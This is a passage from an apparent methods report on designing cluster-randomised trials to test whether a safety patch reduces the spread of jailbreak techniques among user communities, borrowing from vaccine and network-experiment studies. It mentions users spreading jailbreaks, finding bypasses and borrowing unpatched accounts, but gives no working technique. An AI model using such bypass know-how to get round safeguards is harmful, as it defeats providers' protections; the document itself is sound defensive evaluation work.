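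Riggs and Koopman found the same amplification in their day-care model. The vaccine that halved people's chance of catching the infection cut the number infected by 76% when 10% of infections came from outside the group, but by only 39% when 90% did. Assigning whole groups captures this extra benefit, which partly offsets the power lost because members of a group resemble each other. But in *Competing effects of indirect protection and clustering on the power*, Hitchings, Lipsitch and colleagues (2017) simulated vaccine trials in small communities during an emerging epidemic and found that assigning communities never gave more power than assigning individuals in the same population, although the gap was sometimes small.

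That result does not show which design is better for testing patches, because the two designs measure different effects. A company that wants to know the global effect would gain little from a more powerful test of a different effect. The result is still a reason not to expect amplification to make up for the power lost by randomising communities.

Amplification also disappears if the technique spreads very easily. If each user passes it on to 5 others, it reaches more than 99% of the community, and reducing the number of others to 4 only lowers its reach to 98%.

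Chance matters more if only one user introduces the technique to each community, because the technique may then die out early. In this model, the probability that it takes off happens to equal the share of users it reaches if it takes off, so it takes off in 58% of the control communities and 31% of the patched ones. Averaged over all communities, it reaches 34% of users in the control arm and 10% in the patched arm. The patch cuts successes by about 70%, more than before. However, the trial needs about 15 communities per arm instead of 5, because each community ends up either at its full share or close to zero.

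Crossing ties shrink the difference between the arms more than the dilution rule predicts, because each jailbreak that crosses into a patched community starts a further chain of users there. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the patch makes its users pass the technique on to a fifth fewer people. Solving the equation for both arms together gives a reach of 54% in the control arm and 40% in the patched arm. The difference has fallen from 27 points to 14, whereas the rule predicts about 22. If the patch instead makes its users a fifth less likely to learn the technique from any contact, the difference is 17 points.

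The simulation by Staples and colleagues matched the rule because each outbreak stopped at 10%, before these chains had grown long. Carnegie and colleagues likewise assumed that the share of people infected in each cluster stayed roughly constant. If a jailbreak spreads widely during the trial, a company should treat the community counts in the dilution table as too low, unless much of the patch's effect is direct.

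### When to measure

The size of the difference also depends on when the company measures it. Staples and colleagues give a simple equation for an infection from which nobody recovers, which suits a technique that users do not forget and that keeps working. The number of new infections depends on how many people are infected and how many are not, so the spread starts slowly, speeds up and then slows as uninfected people run out.

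The table applies this equation to a hypothetical jailbreak that 1% of users know at the start and that does not spread between communities. Early on, the number of users who know it grows by about 30% a day in the control arm and 25% a day in the patched arm.

| Day | Reached, control arm | Reached, patched arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 16.9% | 11.0% | 5.9 |
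| 15 | 47.6% | 30.0% | 17.6 |
| 20 | 80.3% | 60.0% | 20.3 |
| 30 | 98.8% | 94.8% | 4.0 |
| 40 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |

A trial that ends on day 5 would probably miss the patch's effect, and so would one that ends on day 40, when almost everyone in both arms knows the technique. The day-40 result would still be correct in a sense, because the patch delays the spread by about a week but does not prevent it. Whether that delay is useful depends on what the company can do with the extra time.

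Counting only recent successes is riskier. Between days 20 and 30, the jailbreak reaches another 18.5% of users in the control arm and 34.8% in the patched arm. The control figure is lower because fewer users were left to reach in that arm, but a company that counted only these new successes would conclude that the patch had nearly doubled misuse. Counting everyone who has succeeded since the start of the trial avoids this mistake.

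The best day is hard to choose in advance because it depends on when the jailbreak arrives and how fast it spreads. Spread also starts at different times in different communities, so on any given day some may be at day 5 and others at day 20, which adds variation between communities unrelated to the patch. Halloran and colleagues call the inputs to sample-size calculations "a moving target" in infectious diseases, because a person's risk rises while an epidemic grows and falls once many people are immune. If the company estimated the success rate and k from a quiet month, both may be wrong a month later.

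The problem is less severe when new jailbreaks keep appearing, because some are always at an early stage. It is worst when a patch targets one technique that is already spreading fast. The company may then have only two or three weeks in which the arms differ enough to compare, and setting up the trial could take most of that time.

### When users find a bypass

So far we have assumed that the patch works equally well throughout the trial. Suppose instead that the trial runs for two months and the company compares average monthly success rates. In the first month, 10% of control users and 7% of patched users succeed. Then a bypass spreads through the patched communities, and in the second month 10% succeed in both arms. The averages are 10% and 8.5%. The measured effect is half as large as it would have been without the bypass, so the trial needs nearly 60 communities per arm instead of 14.

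If the bypass is more reliable than the original jailbreak, the patch's effect can reverse. Suppose that 13% of patched users succeed in the second month. Both arms then average 10%, so there is no average effect for the trial to detect, however many communities it includes. A single comparison over the whole period would miss that the patch first lowered the success rate and then raised it.

Crossing makes this even harder to detect. If the bypass also reaches the control arm and raises its rate to 13% in the second month, the averages are 11.5% in the control arm and 10% in the patched arm. The patch appears to prevent 1.5 successes per 100 users, but the average would have been 10% whether the company launched it everywhere or nowhere. The apparent benefit arises because the patch provoked a bypass that raised the rate in the control communities. A larger trial would make the company more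 confident in this wrong answer.

A bypass can also compete with the jailbreak it replaces, since a user with one working method has little reason to look for another. Halloran and colleagues describe a similar complication with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that many people carry in the nose and throat. Carrying one strain makes it harder for another to settle, and the vaccine protects against only some strains. This competition can make the vaccine look more or less effective than it is. In a patch trial, the original jailbreak might become rarer in the patched arm partly because users have switched to the bypass.

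The comparison usually has the most power before anyone finds a bypass, so the company has a reason to keep the trial short. In the example, stopping after the first month gives 81% power with 14 communities per arm. But a company that plans to keep the patch in place for a year needs to know how well it works after someone finds a bypass. It should make the trial long enough to measure this and include enough communities to detect the smaller average effect. Its records of earlier patches can help it plan, because they show how long reworked versions of the blocked jailbreaks took to appear and how many users adopted them.

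## Drawing the boundaries of the communities

A company that needs more communities can sometimes split the ones it has, for example by treating the channels of a large chat server as separate communities. It can also merge two servers that share many members, so that both always get the same assignment. Larger communities keep more of the spread of jailbreaks inside them, which preserves the difference between the arms, but they give the trial fewer independent observations.

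### What a merger costs

The running trial has 14 communities per arm, with 300 measured users in each. If the company merged pairs of communities that share many members, each arm would have seven communities of 600 measured users, and fewer ties would cross between the arms.

How much information the trial loses by merging communities in pairs depends on how similar their success rates are. If the rates are unrelated, high and low rates partly cancel within each pair, and the trial loses little beyond having fewer communities from which to estimate the noise. If the two communities in a pair always have the same rate, nothing cancels, and the company has about half as much information. The next table gives the power in both cases for a patch that works only through users' contacts, so the dilution rule applies.

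| γ before merging | γ after merging | Power before | Power after, if rates are unrelated | Power after, if rates are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 30% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 63% | 69% | 48% |

A merger that removes a lot of crossing is worthwhile in both cases, but one that removes only a little can reduce power. A merger can also reduce power when much of the patch's effect is direct, because crossing then lowers power less. If half of the effect is direct, the merger in the first row changes power from 57% to 69% or 48%, depending on the case.

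Linked communities probably resemble each other, since people join servers where others share their interests. *Optimal Design under Interference, Homophily, and Robustness Trade-offs* (2026) warns that clusters drawn around like-minded groups can differ so much that the treated or untreated sample becomes unrepresentative. For example, if the company merged the three servers most devoted to jailbreaking, most of the misuse in the trial could end up in one arm. Before merging any communities, the company should check its logs to see how closely the success rates of linked communities have moved together.

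### A formula for the trade-off

Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Causal clustering*, put both sides of the trade-off into one formula. They consider a trial that assigns each cluster by the toss of a coin and estimates the global effect by comparing the averages of the two arms. The largest squared error to expect is approximately

worst-case squared error = ψ × Σnⱼ²/n² + φ² × b²

The first term is noise. There are n users in total and nⱼ in cluster j, so Σnⱼ²/n² is the sum of the clusters' squared shares of users. For K clusters of equal size the sum is 1/K, so doubling the number of clusters halves the noise. Unequal sizes raise the sum. If one of 28 communities contains half of all users and the others share the rest equally, it is 0.26, about the same as for four equal communities. The constant ψ is the square of twice the largest possible outcome, so it is 4 when users score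 0 or 1.

The second term is the squared bias, where b is again the outside share. The largest spillover, φ, is the most that a user's chance of success could change if all their contacts got the patch and nothing else changed. About half of the outside ties lead to the other arm, so each arm's rate can be off by φ × b/2, and the difference between the arms by φ × b. This is the dilution rule in another form. If the patch works only through contacts, φ is the whole global effect, and the trial measures a fraction 1 − b, or 1 − 2γ, of it.

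Assigning individuals is the extreme case in which every user is a separate cluster. The noise almost disappears, but every tie leads outside, so b is 1 and the bias can be as large as φ. Comparing the two errors gives a rule for choosing between the designs. With K equal clusters, assigning clusters is better if

φ > √(ψ / (K × (1 − b²)))

With 100 clusters, a b of 0.5 and a ψ of 4, the threshold is √(4/75), or 0.23, so patching all of a user's contacts would have to change that user's chance of success by at least 23 percentage points. On the messaging network of all Facebook users, Viviano and colleagues found a threshold of 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. Their preferred clusters there were as good as about 500,000 equal clusters with no ties between them.

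The patch trial has 28 communities. If b is 0.25, the threshold is 39 points. No patch could reach it, because only 10% of users succeed without a patch. Taken literally, the rule therefore favours assigning individuals.

But a ψ of 4 allows for every user succeeding, which is far from true here. Viviano and colleagues recommend setting ψ to between one and four times the variance of the outcomes, after adjusting for what the company already knows about its users. With a variance of 0.09 and no adjustment, the threshold falls to between 6 and 12 points. This is still too cautious, because the noise term treats each community as a single observation, as if all its members succeeded or failed together.

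It is better to use the noise that the company expects in its own trial. For 14 communities per arm, the earlier sample-size calculation implies a squared standard error of 0.000103. A trial that assigned the same 8,400 users individually would have one of about 0.000037. The two designs are equally accurate when

0.000103 + φ² × 0.25² = 0.000037 + φ²

The solution is a φ of about 0.8 percentage points, so assigning communities gives the more accurate estimate if contacts account for more than 0.8 of the patch's 3 percentage points. That seems likely for jailbreaks that people mostly learn from one another, but unlikely for those that users work out alone.

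### When a jailbreak travels more than one step

Viviano and colleagues assume that spillovers are small. They had in mind experiments such as online advertising, where a treatment's whole effect may be 0.005 standard deviations. The drop from 10% to 7% is about 20 times as large. Their condition also limits φ multiplied by the square of the largest number of contacts, so it becomes stricter as people have more contacts. If everyone on a server with 1,000 members counts as a contact, that square is about a million. Only the noise term depends on this condition, so the bound of φ × b on the bias also holds for large spillovers.

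The formula's other main assumption, that a user's outcome depends only on the assignments of the user and their direct contacts, is a bigger problem. A jailbreak can travel through a chain of people, so a patch can affect someone several steps away.

How much this matters depends on how many others each user passes the jailbreak on to. If the average is 0.5, one user leads to 0.5 further users at the first step, 0.25 at the second and so on, for a total of one. Half of that total are direct contacts. If the average is 0.8, the total is four, and only a fifth are direct contacts. Above 1, each step reaches more people than the last until few new users are left to reach.

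The paper suggests treating friends of friends as contacts if they matter as much as friends do. Friends of friends are more likely than friends to belong to another community. If a quarter of ties lead outside, about 44% of two-step chains end outside (1 − 0.75², ignoring the few that return), as do about 58% of three-step chains. A company that draws boundaries using only direct ties will therefore tend to make its communities too small.

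Viviano and colleagues tested their method on a network of 7,649 people from an experiment with insurance in rural China. On average, about half of a person's connections led outside the village, so villages made poor clusters. They instead drew clusters with an algorithm designed to minimise their formula. They scored each method by adding its squared bias to its noise, weighting the noise one to three times as heavily as the squared bias.

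| Method of drawing clusters | Excess error when only contacts' assignments matter | Excess error when contacts' outcomes matter |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm based on the formula | 0–0.2% | 34% |
| Spectral clustering, set to about three people per cluster | 26–52% | 1% |
| Louvain | 8–28% | 162% |

The excess is measured against the best method at each weighting. Louvain is a widely used algorithm that looks for groups with many more ties inside them than chance would produce. Spectral clustering also groups people by their ties, but here the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance.

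Jailbreaks are closer to the case in the last column, because what people pass on depends on whether it worked for them. Groups of three may not suit a patch trial, since the simulation based the strength of the spillovers on farmers' decisions about insurance. But the ranking of the methods changed almost completely while the network stayed the same, so to choose the boundaries, the company needs some idea of how far a jailbreak typically travels as well as a map of who is connected to whom.

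### Distance on a map and distance online

Another way to handle long chains is to assume that everyone can affect everyone else, but that the effect weakens with distance. *Rate-Optimal Cluster-Randomized Designs for Spatial Interference* (Leung, 2021) analyses trials of this kind where distance is geographic. For example, more policing in one neighbourhood might push crime into the next.

Large clusters work well on a map because a smaller share of people live near a border. A square twice as wide has four times the area but only twice the border, so that share halves. Larger clusters therefore reduce bias, but there are fewer of them, which increases noise. With m clusters among n people, and interference that fades about as slowly as the theory allows, the squared bias is roughly proportional to (m/n)² and the noise to 1/m. The two shrink at the same rate when m grows in proportion to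 n^(2/3). Leung suggests n^(2/3) itself as a cautious default, which gives 100 clusters of 10 for 1,000 people and 10,000 clusters of 100 for a million.

Halving the error under this rule takes eight times as many people, compared with four times as many in an ordinary trial. The theory gives only the rate at which the number of clusters should grow, so n^(2/3) could be far from the best number for any one trial.

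In simulations, the method broke down gradually. When interference faded slightly more slowly than the theory allows, a trial with 1,000 people in 100 clusters gave an average estimate of 1.49, with a bias of 0.08. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time.

In *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference*, Leung (2023) recommends compact clusters of similar size, because people near the boundaries cause most of the bias. Leung is pessimistic about extending this approach from maps to networks. The approach requires many clusters that have few outside ties for their size, and some networks have only a handful of these or none. Leung adds that clusters based on an online network of people who live far apart would probably violate the paper's assumptions.

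For jailbreaks, the natural measure of distance is the number of steps from one user to another. But all users of the same public website are effectively neighbours, so interference through the site does not fade with distance.

Public websites limit how much boundaries can achieve. Under the earlier correction, if w is the share of first uses that come from these sites, γ is at least w/2, even if no direct ties cross between the arms. In the example, w ranged from 20% to 55%, so the minimum γ is between 0.10 and 0.28. With 14 communities per arm and no direct effect, power would be at most 63% if w is 20% and at most 25% if w is 55%.

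A high w also reduces the benefit of merging communities. The merger in the first row of the earlier table raised power from 30% to at most 59%. If 55% of first uses come from websites, the same merger raises power from 10% to at most 17%. A company should therefore estimate w before it puts much work into redrawing its communities.

### Equal or unequal communities

Facebook's engineers found that clusters of unequal size could work better than equal ones, even though equal sizes reduce the formula's noise term. For *Network experimentation at scale*, they used two algorithms to divide a network of about 2 billion users and 90 billion ties. One repeatedly split the network in half to produce between 131,072 and 1,048,576 clusters of similar size. The other, Louvain, produced many small clusters and a few very large ones.

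For each set of clusters, the engineers simulated trials in which both arms received the same treatment. They used the noise in the results to calculate the smallest effect a real trial could detect with 95% power. Louvain clusters contained a much larger share of ties, with similar precision. The engineers adjusted for users' pre-trial behaviour, which removes much of the noise that unequal cluster sizes create.

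Viviano and colleagues found a similar advantage on Facebook's friendship network. They compared the version of Louvain with the most clusters against the equal-sized clustering with the fewest. Depending on how many weak ties they dropped, 0.2% to 17% of an average user's ties led outside the Louvain clusters, compared with 38% to 40% for the equal-sized ones. But a method that works well on friendships may work less well on a particular activity. In Facebook's experiment with replies to Stories, Louvain clusters based on past Stories interactions kept only about 40% of ties inside.

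Unequal clusters probably lose their advantage when there are only a few dozen communities. When sizes vary, chance determines how many users each arm contains as well as how many succeed, and this slightly biases the average per user. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of clusters, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. The engineers could ignore the bias with a million clusters, where it is roughly a thousandth of the noise, but with 14 clusters per arm it could be around a quarter of the noise.

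The engineers also warn that their estimates can perform poorly if a few outlying clusters contain a substantial fraction of all users, and one popular chat server could easily be such a cluster. The company would have only 28 communities to estimate how strongly to adjust for past behaviour.

Louvain is still useful with so few communities for finding which servers belong together. The company can then set a maximum size and split any larger group where doing so cuts the fewest ties. Measuring 300 users in each community, as in the running example, removes most of the remaining noise due to size.

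The company will usually have only a few realistic sets of boundaries, such as the existing servers, merged pairs of servers and the groups that Louvain finds. *Low-order outcomes and clustered designs* (Eichhorn, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to choose among them. It derives an upper limit on the noise, and this limit rises with the size of the largest cluster and with the number of clusters that influence any one person.

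The second factor matters because some analyses compare only users whose contacts all have the patch with users whose contacts all lack it. The chance that a user and all their contacts get the patch is 1 in 2 if they belong to one community, but 1 in 32 if they are spread over five. The few of these users who qualify must then represent all the others, which makes the result very noisy. Eichhorn and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that the effects of individual contacts, or of small groups of contacts, add up.

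In their simulations, the clusters with the lowest limit on the error consistently performed well across different networks and patterns of response. But like Viviano and colleagues, they assume that only direct contacts matter. For jailbreaks that travel further, the company can use the method to discard the worst candidates, but should not rely on it to choose between two with similar limits.

### Why the more powerful design can be the wrong one

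Randomising individuals rather than communities would avoid the need to draw boundaries, and it often gives more power, as it did in vaccine simulations by Hitchings and colleagues. They also found that a trial with fewer, larger communities can lose less power than planners traditionally expect.

One reason is that working in fewer places may allow the researchers to vaccinate a larger share of each community, which increases the effect they measure. A company faces a similar choice if it must ask chat users to link their accounts before it can patch everyone on a server. In the earlier example of a stronger patch, covering half of a community reduced successes from 100 to 65 per 1,000 users, and covering everyone reduced them to 40. With 300 measured users per community and a k of 0.25, the trial would need 10 communities per arm at half coverage and 4 at full coverage.

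The other reason is that infections arrive from outside more often in a larger community, so more people fall ill and the trial has more cases to compare. Suppose each member of a user community has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in a new jailbreak during the trial. At least one would arrive in 26% of communities with 300 members and in 95% of those with 3,000. The extra arrivals help only if the jailbreaks come from outside the trial and would have appeared without the patch, so that they do not dilute the difference between the arms.

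Individual assignment misses the part of the benefit that the treatment and control groups share. Halloran and colleagues point out that some interventions, such as malaria vaccines that only stop people passing the parasite on, have no direct effect on the people who receive them. A trial that assigned individuals within a community to such a vaccine would find almost no benefit, however many people it included.

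The problem is easier to miss when a patch works partly through contacts, because power can stay almost the same while the estimate shrinks. Suppose the 3-point drop in the running example is half direct and half through contacts, and a quarter of ties lead outside the community. Assigning 14 communities to each arm gives about 70% power and an average estimate of 2.6 points. Assigning the same 8,400 users individually gives about 69% power, but the average estimate is only 1.5 points.

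Measuring 1,000 users from each community raises the individual trial's power above 99%, compared with 82% for the trial that assigns communities. But suppose the company will launch the patch only if the estimated benefit is at least 2 points, and the true benefit is 3, so it should launch. The individual trial would lead it to reject the patch about 93% of the time, compared with about 24% for the community trial.

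## Choosing a design that limits or measures spillover

Communities exchange some jailbreaks even when their boundaries are drawn well. The company can measure only the users whom this exchange hardly affects, vary who gets the patch so that it can estimate the size of the spillover, or vary when communities get the patch. Most of these changes reduce power, and some reduce it too much for a trial with 28 communities.

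### Measuring only well-insulated users

In a buffer-zone design, the company still patches whole communities but compares only the members with few ties outside their community. The other members get the same assignment as the rest of their community and act as a buffer between the measured users and the other arm. Epidemiologists call this the fried-egg approach, with the measured people as the yolk.

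*Re-evaluating herd protection by Vi typhoid vaccine in a cluster randomized trial* (Ali, Sur and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a trial in a crowded part of Kolkata. The trial had randomly assigned 80 clusters, with about 63,000 residents, to a typhoid vaccine or a control hepatitis A vaccine. The researchers suspected that infections from neighbouring clusters had made the typhoid vaccine look less effective than it was, so they ranked households by distance from the edge of their cluster and repeated the analysis on the innermost ones.

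| Households analysed | Typhoid cases, typhoid vaccine | Typhoid cases, control vaccine | Total protection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 96 | 61% (41 to 75) |
| Innermost three-quarters | 26 | 66 | 58% (34 to 74) |
| Innermost half | 16 | 46 | 62% (32 to 78) |
| Innermost quarter | 4 | 22 | 82% (48 to 94) |

The rise to 82% is weak evidence that a buffer works, although it is in the expected direction. Protection changed only at the last step, where there were four cases in one arm and 22 in the other. Four more cases among vaccinated people would have lowered the estimate to about two-thirds. Indirect protection, the benefit to people who had neither vaccine, should gain most from a buffer because outside infection reduces it most. But the estimate fell from 44% in whole clusters to −14% in the innermost quarter, where each arm had only five cases and the interval ran from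 −298% to 68%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is no real statistical basis for comparing the innermost quarter with the whole cluster.

People in the middle of a cluster may also differ from people at its edge in ways unrelated to spillover. The researchers adjusted their whole-cluster estimate of overall protection for age, religion, household spending and distance to a clinic, but they had too few cases in the innermost quarter to do the same there.

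The problem is probably worse for jailbreaks. Users with few outside ties tend to belong to a single server and may be casual users who give up as soon as a patch blocks them. Users with many outside ties are more likely to bring in new techniques and look for bypasses. A trial that measured only the first group could overstate the benefit of launching the patch, even if it removed all spillover. The company should also choose the insulated users based on ties that existed before the trial, because the patch may prompt people to look for contacts elsewhere.

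The effect on power of measuring only insulated users depends on how many there are. In the running example, the patch lowers the share of successful users from 10% to 7% and works only through contacts. If a quarter of all ties cross between the arms, a trial with 14 communities per arm has 30% power. If only a tenth of the insulated users' ties cross, and the company already measures 300 users per community and keeps the best-insulated 75, power rises only to 35%, because the smaller sample cancels most of the gain. If the communities are large enough to supply 300 such insulated users each, power rises to 63%, or to about 49% if insulated users succeed half as often as everyone else.

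A buffer also can't stop jailbreaks that spread through a public website or a chain of people. For example, if a user has no outside ties but a quarter of their contacts' ties lead outside, a quarter of the two-step chains that reach the user still start in another community.

### Patching different shares of each community

In a two-stage design, the company first assigns each community a share of users to patch, such as 20% or 80%, and then picks the users at random. Comparing patched with unpatched users in the same community gives the direct effect. Comparing unpatched users in communities with different shares gives the spillover.

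*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) gives formulas for the number of clusters such a trial needs. The number depends on the same quantities as in an ordinary cluster-randomised trial, plus the shares treated. The paper applies the formulas to a health insurance experiment in India that offered free enrolment to 50%, 70% or 90% of households in each of 436 villages. The table gives the number of villages a future trial would need for 80% power to detect an effect of five percentage points on hospital visits.

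| Outcome | Intracluster correlation | Direct effect, averaged over shares | Direct effect at each share | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits, midway survey | 0.42 | 585 | 803 | 2,230 |
| Hospital visits, final survey | 0.11 | 323 | 400 | 857 |

Detecting spillover requires two to four times as many villages as detecting the average direct effect. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of villages in one of the groups, which a planner could increase. In the actual experiment, none of the spillover estimates was statistically significant, even with 436 villages.

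A patch trial would have the same difficulty. Suppose half of the 3-point drop is direct and half comes through contacts. In a half-patched community, the jailbreak success rate among unpatched users would then be 9.25% instead of 10%. The company would need 244 communities in each group to detect that difference if it measured 300 unpatched users per community. Patching 80% of users instead of half would reduce this to 93, still far more than 14.

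The direct effect is much easier to detect because differences between communities largely cancel when the company compares users within the same community. With eight half-patched communities, the test would have about 80% power if the company measured 1,000 patched and 1,000 unpatched users in each.

The company loses precision about the global effect. If it patches 20% of users in half the communities and 80% in the rest, and each extra patched user helps equally, the average success rates are 9.4% and 7.6%. The difference is 1.8 percentage points instead of 3, so the trial needs 36 communities in each group instead of 14. The company must also extrapolate to 0% and 100%, and the straight line it would use may be wrong, because a jailbreak might keep spreading until 90% of a community has the patch and then die out.

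A safer design includes some communities with no patched users and some where everyone has the patch. With 28 communities, the company could leave 10 unpatched, patch 10 fully and patch half the users in the other eight. This design would have 66% power to detect the global effect, compared with 81% if the company used all 28 communities for that purpose.

Without spillover, a two-stage design can be more precise than all-or-nothing assignment. Jiang and colleagues derive a ratio of the two variances, and the two-stage variance is about half as large for communities with shares of 20% and 80%, 300 measured users and the running example's intracluster correlation. But a company that expected no spillover could get an even more precise estimate by randomising individual users.

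The design has two further weaknesses for jailbreaks. First, Jiang and colleagues assume that a user's outcome depends on how many others in the cluster have the treatment, not on which ones. That is doubtful in a community where one prominent member supplies most of the techniques. Second, in a half-patched community, a user whom the patch blocks can turn to hundreds of other members to borrow an unpatched account.

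### Running two kinds of assignment side by side

A mixed experiment assigns the patch to some users individually and to others by cluster, then compares the two estimates of its effect. If users do not affect one another, the estimates should be the same apart from chance, because a patched user's results would not depend on whether their contacts also have the patch. A difference larger than chance can explain indicates spillover.

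Facebook uses this as its default design for network experiments. *Network experimentation at scale* describes a two-week test of a new way to reply to Stories, the short posts that disappear after a day. The new layout hid most emojis behind a button, so viewers sent fewer of them. The engineers also wanted to know how the change affected the people who posted the stories.

| Change in emoji replies | Individual assignment | Cluster assignment |
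|---|---|---|
| Sent by viewers | −23.6% | −23.8% |
| Received by creators | +0.7% (not significant) | −6.4% |

Individual assignment missed the effect on creators because creators in both groups received replies from a similar mix of viewers. A full launch should reduce replies sent and replies received by about the same amount, roughly 24%, because every reply sent is also received. Cluster assignment detected only about a quarter of that reduction in replies received.

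Received emoji replies fell by less than the clusters' ties would suggest. About 40% of ties lay inside clusters, so we would expect a drop of roughly 40% of 23.8%, or 9.5%. The actual drop of 6.4% would fit if only 27% of replies came from inside the creator's cluster. The shortfall was proportionally larger for text replies. Viewers sent 11.1% more of them, which implies a rise of 4.4% for creators, but creators received only 2.0% more. The engineers drew the clusters from past interactions, and people may have replied to different friends during the test, which could explain the gap. A company that uses old ties to estimate the share of interactions that cross clusters should expect the true share to be higher.

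Another Facebook test shows spillover in the opposite direction. The company gave more prominence to job adverts that had no applicants yet. Applications to these jobs rose by 71.8% when Facebook assigned users individually and by 49.7% when it assigned whole commuting areas. Individual assignment exaggerated the effect because a control user's application no longer counted as the first once a treated user had applied for the same job. The cluster estimate had a margin of error of 17.8 percentage points, against 5.1 for the individual one, even though Facebook divides the world into nearly 20,000 commuting areas.

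Twenty-eight communities are too few for a mixed experiment. If the company assigned 14 communities as wholes and randomised individual users in the other 14, power to detect the global effect would fall from 81% to 49%. Suppose again that half of the effect comes through contacts, so that assigning whole communities should show an effect of 3 points and randomising individuals an effect of 1.5 points. The company would have only a 13% chance of detecting the gap. Even if the individual estimate had no error, the company would need 52 communities per arm in the cluster part to detect the gap reliably. The design suits a company that can draw hundreds of communities from its own data.

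### Starting the trial where a jailbreak appears

When a jailbreak is rare, most communities in an ordinary trial never encounter it and so provide little information. In a ring design, researchers wait until someone detects a new case, then enrol the people around it.

The best-known example, described in *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), tested an Ebola vaccine in Guinea in 2015. After each confirmed case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. It then randomly assigned the whole ring to be vaccinated either immediately or 21 days later. The team formed a new ring around a later patient only if at least 60% of that patient's contacts were not already in an earlier ring, which limited overlap between rings.

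*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports that, from the tenth day after assignment, none of the vaccinated people in the 51 immediate rings fell ill, compared with 16 eligible people in the 47 delayed rings. Halloran and colleagues argue that spreading the vaccine randomly across the population would have left the trial without enough power for a conclusive result.

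A patch trial could gain as much. In the earlier example of a rare jailbreak, 50 users per 100,000 succeeded in the control arm and 25 per 100,000 in the patched arm, and a trial with 1,000 users per community needed 105 communities per arm. If the company enrolled only communities close to a fresh outbreak, and both rates there were ten times as high, it would need 21 communities per arm.

Standard formulas can also underestimate the sample size needed here. *Using simulation to aid trial design* (Hitchings, Grais and Lipsitch, 2017) simulated a ring trial like the one in Guinea. A standard calculation gave 7,100 participants for 80% power, but the simulation, which followed each infection through the ring, gave 8,900. The result depended heavily on which cases the researchers counted. They used a 21-day window starting on day 16, because an earlier window would have included people infected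 before the vaccine could protect them, and a much later one would have contained few cases.

A patch works at once, even on users who already know the jailbreak, so the company can start counting on the day it switches the patch on. Deploying the patch quickly matters more, because in the simulations a delay between forming a ring and vaccinating it reduced the measured effect. In the earlier example of a fast-spreading jailbreak, 17% of users knew it by day 10 and 80% by day 20. If the company took ten days to notice the jailbreak and another ten to build a patch, most of the users who would ever succeed with it would already have done so. A ring trial is therefore more practical for a broad filter that is ready before the jailbreak appears.

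Faster detection can also reduce power. When health workers in the simulation found and isolated patients sooner in both arms, the vaccine had fewer infections left to prevent. The same would happen if the company banned every account it caught using the new jailbreak.

The company could split the ring of communities around each jailbreak between the arms, but these are probably its most closely linked communities, so there would be a lot of spillover. Or it could assign each ring as a whole, as in Guinea, but each jailbreak would then provide only one observation. A trial with 21 rings per arm would then need 42 new jailbreaks that spread, and the 2023 collection by Shen and colleagues contained only 11 large families. Also, a jailbreak that first appears on a public website has no ring around it.

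### Patching every community in random order

In a staged rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, every community starts without the patch and gets it at a randomly chosen time. Kahn and colleagues give limited vaccine supplies as one reason to stage a rollout. A company can switch on software everywhere in minutes, but it may still prefer to go slowly to catch false alarms before they affect everyone.

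The weakness is that unpatched observations come mostly from the start of the trial and patched ones from the end. Suppose the company patches seven of its 28 communities each month from the second month, and the patch does nothing, but the jailbreak is becoming less popular.

| Month | Unpatched communities | Patched communities | Success rate in all communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 10% |
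| 2 | 21 | 7 | 9% |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 8% |
| 4 | 7 | 21 | 7% |
| 5 | 0 | 28 | 6% |

Averaged over the trial, the success rate is 9% in unpatched communities and 7% in patched ones, so a useless patch seems to prevent more than a fifth of successes. If the jailbreak were gaining popularity instead, a good patch could look useless. Comparing patched and unpatched communities only within the same month corrects this. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, recommend always adjusting for such trends and cite a review in which 67% of published trials did not. In month 3, the within-month comparison is the same as the ordinary trial with 14 communities per arm.

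A rollout can also provide information about spillover, because unpatched communities gain patched neighbours as it proceeds. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) shows that repeated measurements during a rollout can replace a map of who influences whom. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) adds that assigning well-chosen clusters may improve the estimate. Not needing a map is useful for studying jailbreaks, since many of the ties through which they spread are private.

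However, jailbreak success in unpatched communities could fall because of spillover or because users slowly lose interest in the jailbreak. If half of all ties lead outside the community and a patch that works only through contacts would lower the success rate from 10% to 7%, spillover alone would lower the rate in unpatched communities to about 8.8% by month 4. A slow loss of interest could produce the same decline. To tell the two apart, the company needs some communities with no ties to the rest, or a record of how popular the jailbreak is elsewhere.

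Staged rollouts lose still more power during outbreaks. Diakite, Mooring and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Ordered Stepped-Wedge Cluster Trial Designs for Detecting Ebola Vaccine Efficacy*, simulated a rollout to 14 clusters of 430 people each during Sierra Leone's epidemic. With a vaccine that was 90% effective, a rollout in random order had only 14% to 32% power, because infection risk varied widely by place and time. Power rose to between 67% and 91% when they picked each week's cluster at random from the four or five at highest predicted risk and used the rest of that group as controls. A company could similarly pick the next community to patch at random from those where a jailbreak is growing fastest.

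Another option is to remove the patch partway through the trial, so that each community serves as its own control, which can greatly reduce the number of communities needed. Reich and Milstone (2014), in *Improving efficiency in cluster-randomized study design and implementation*, examined a trial of antibacterial washing in hospitals in which each cluster switched between washing and no washing after six months. They calculated that a trial without the switch would have needed about 40 more clusters for the same power. But they warn that switching fails when people learn something in the first period, because they keep that knowledge after the switch.

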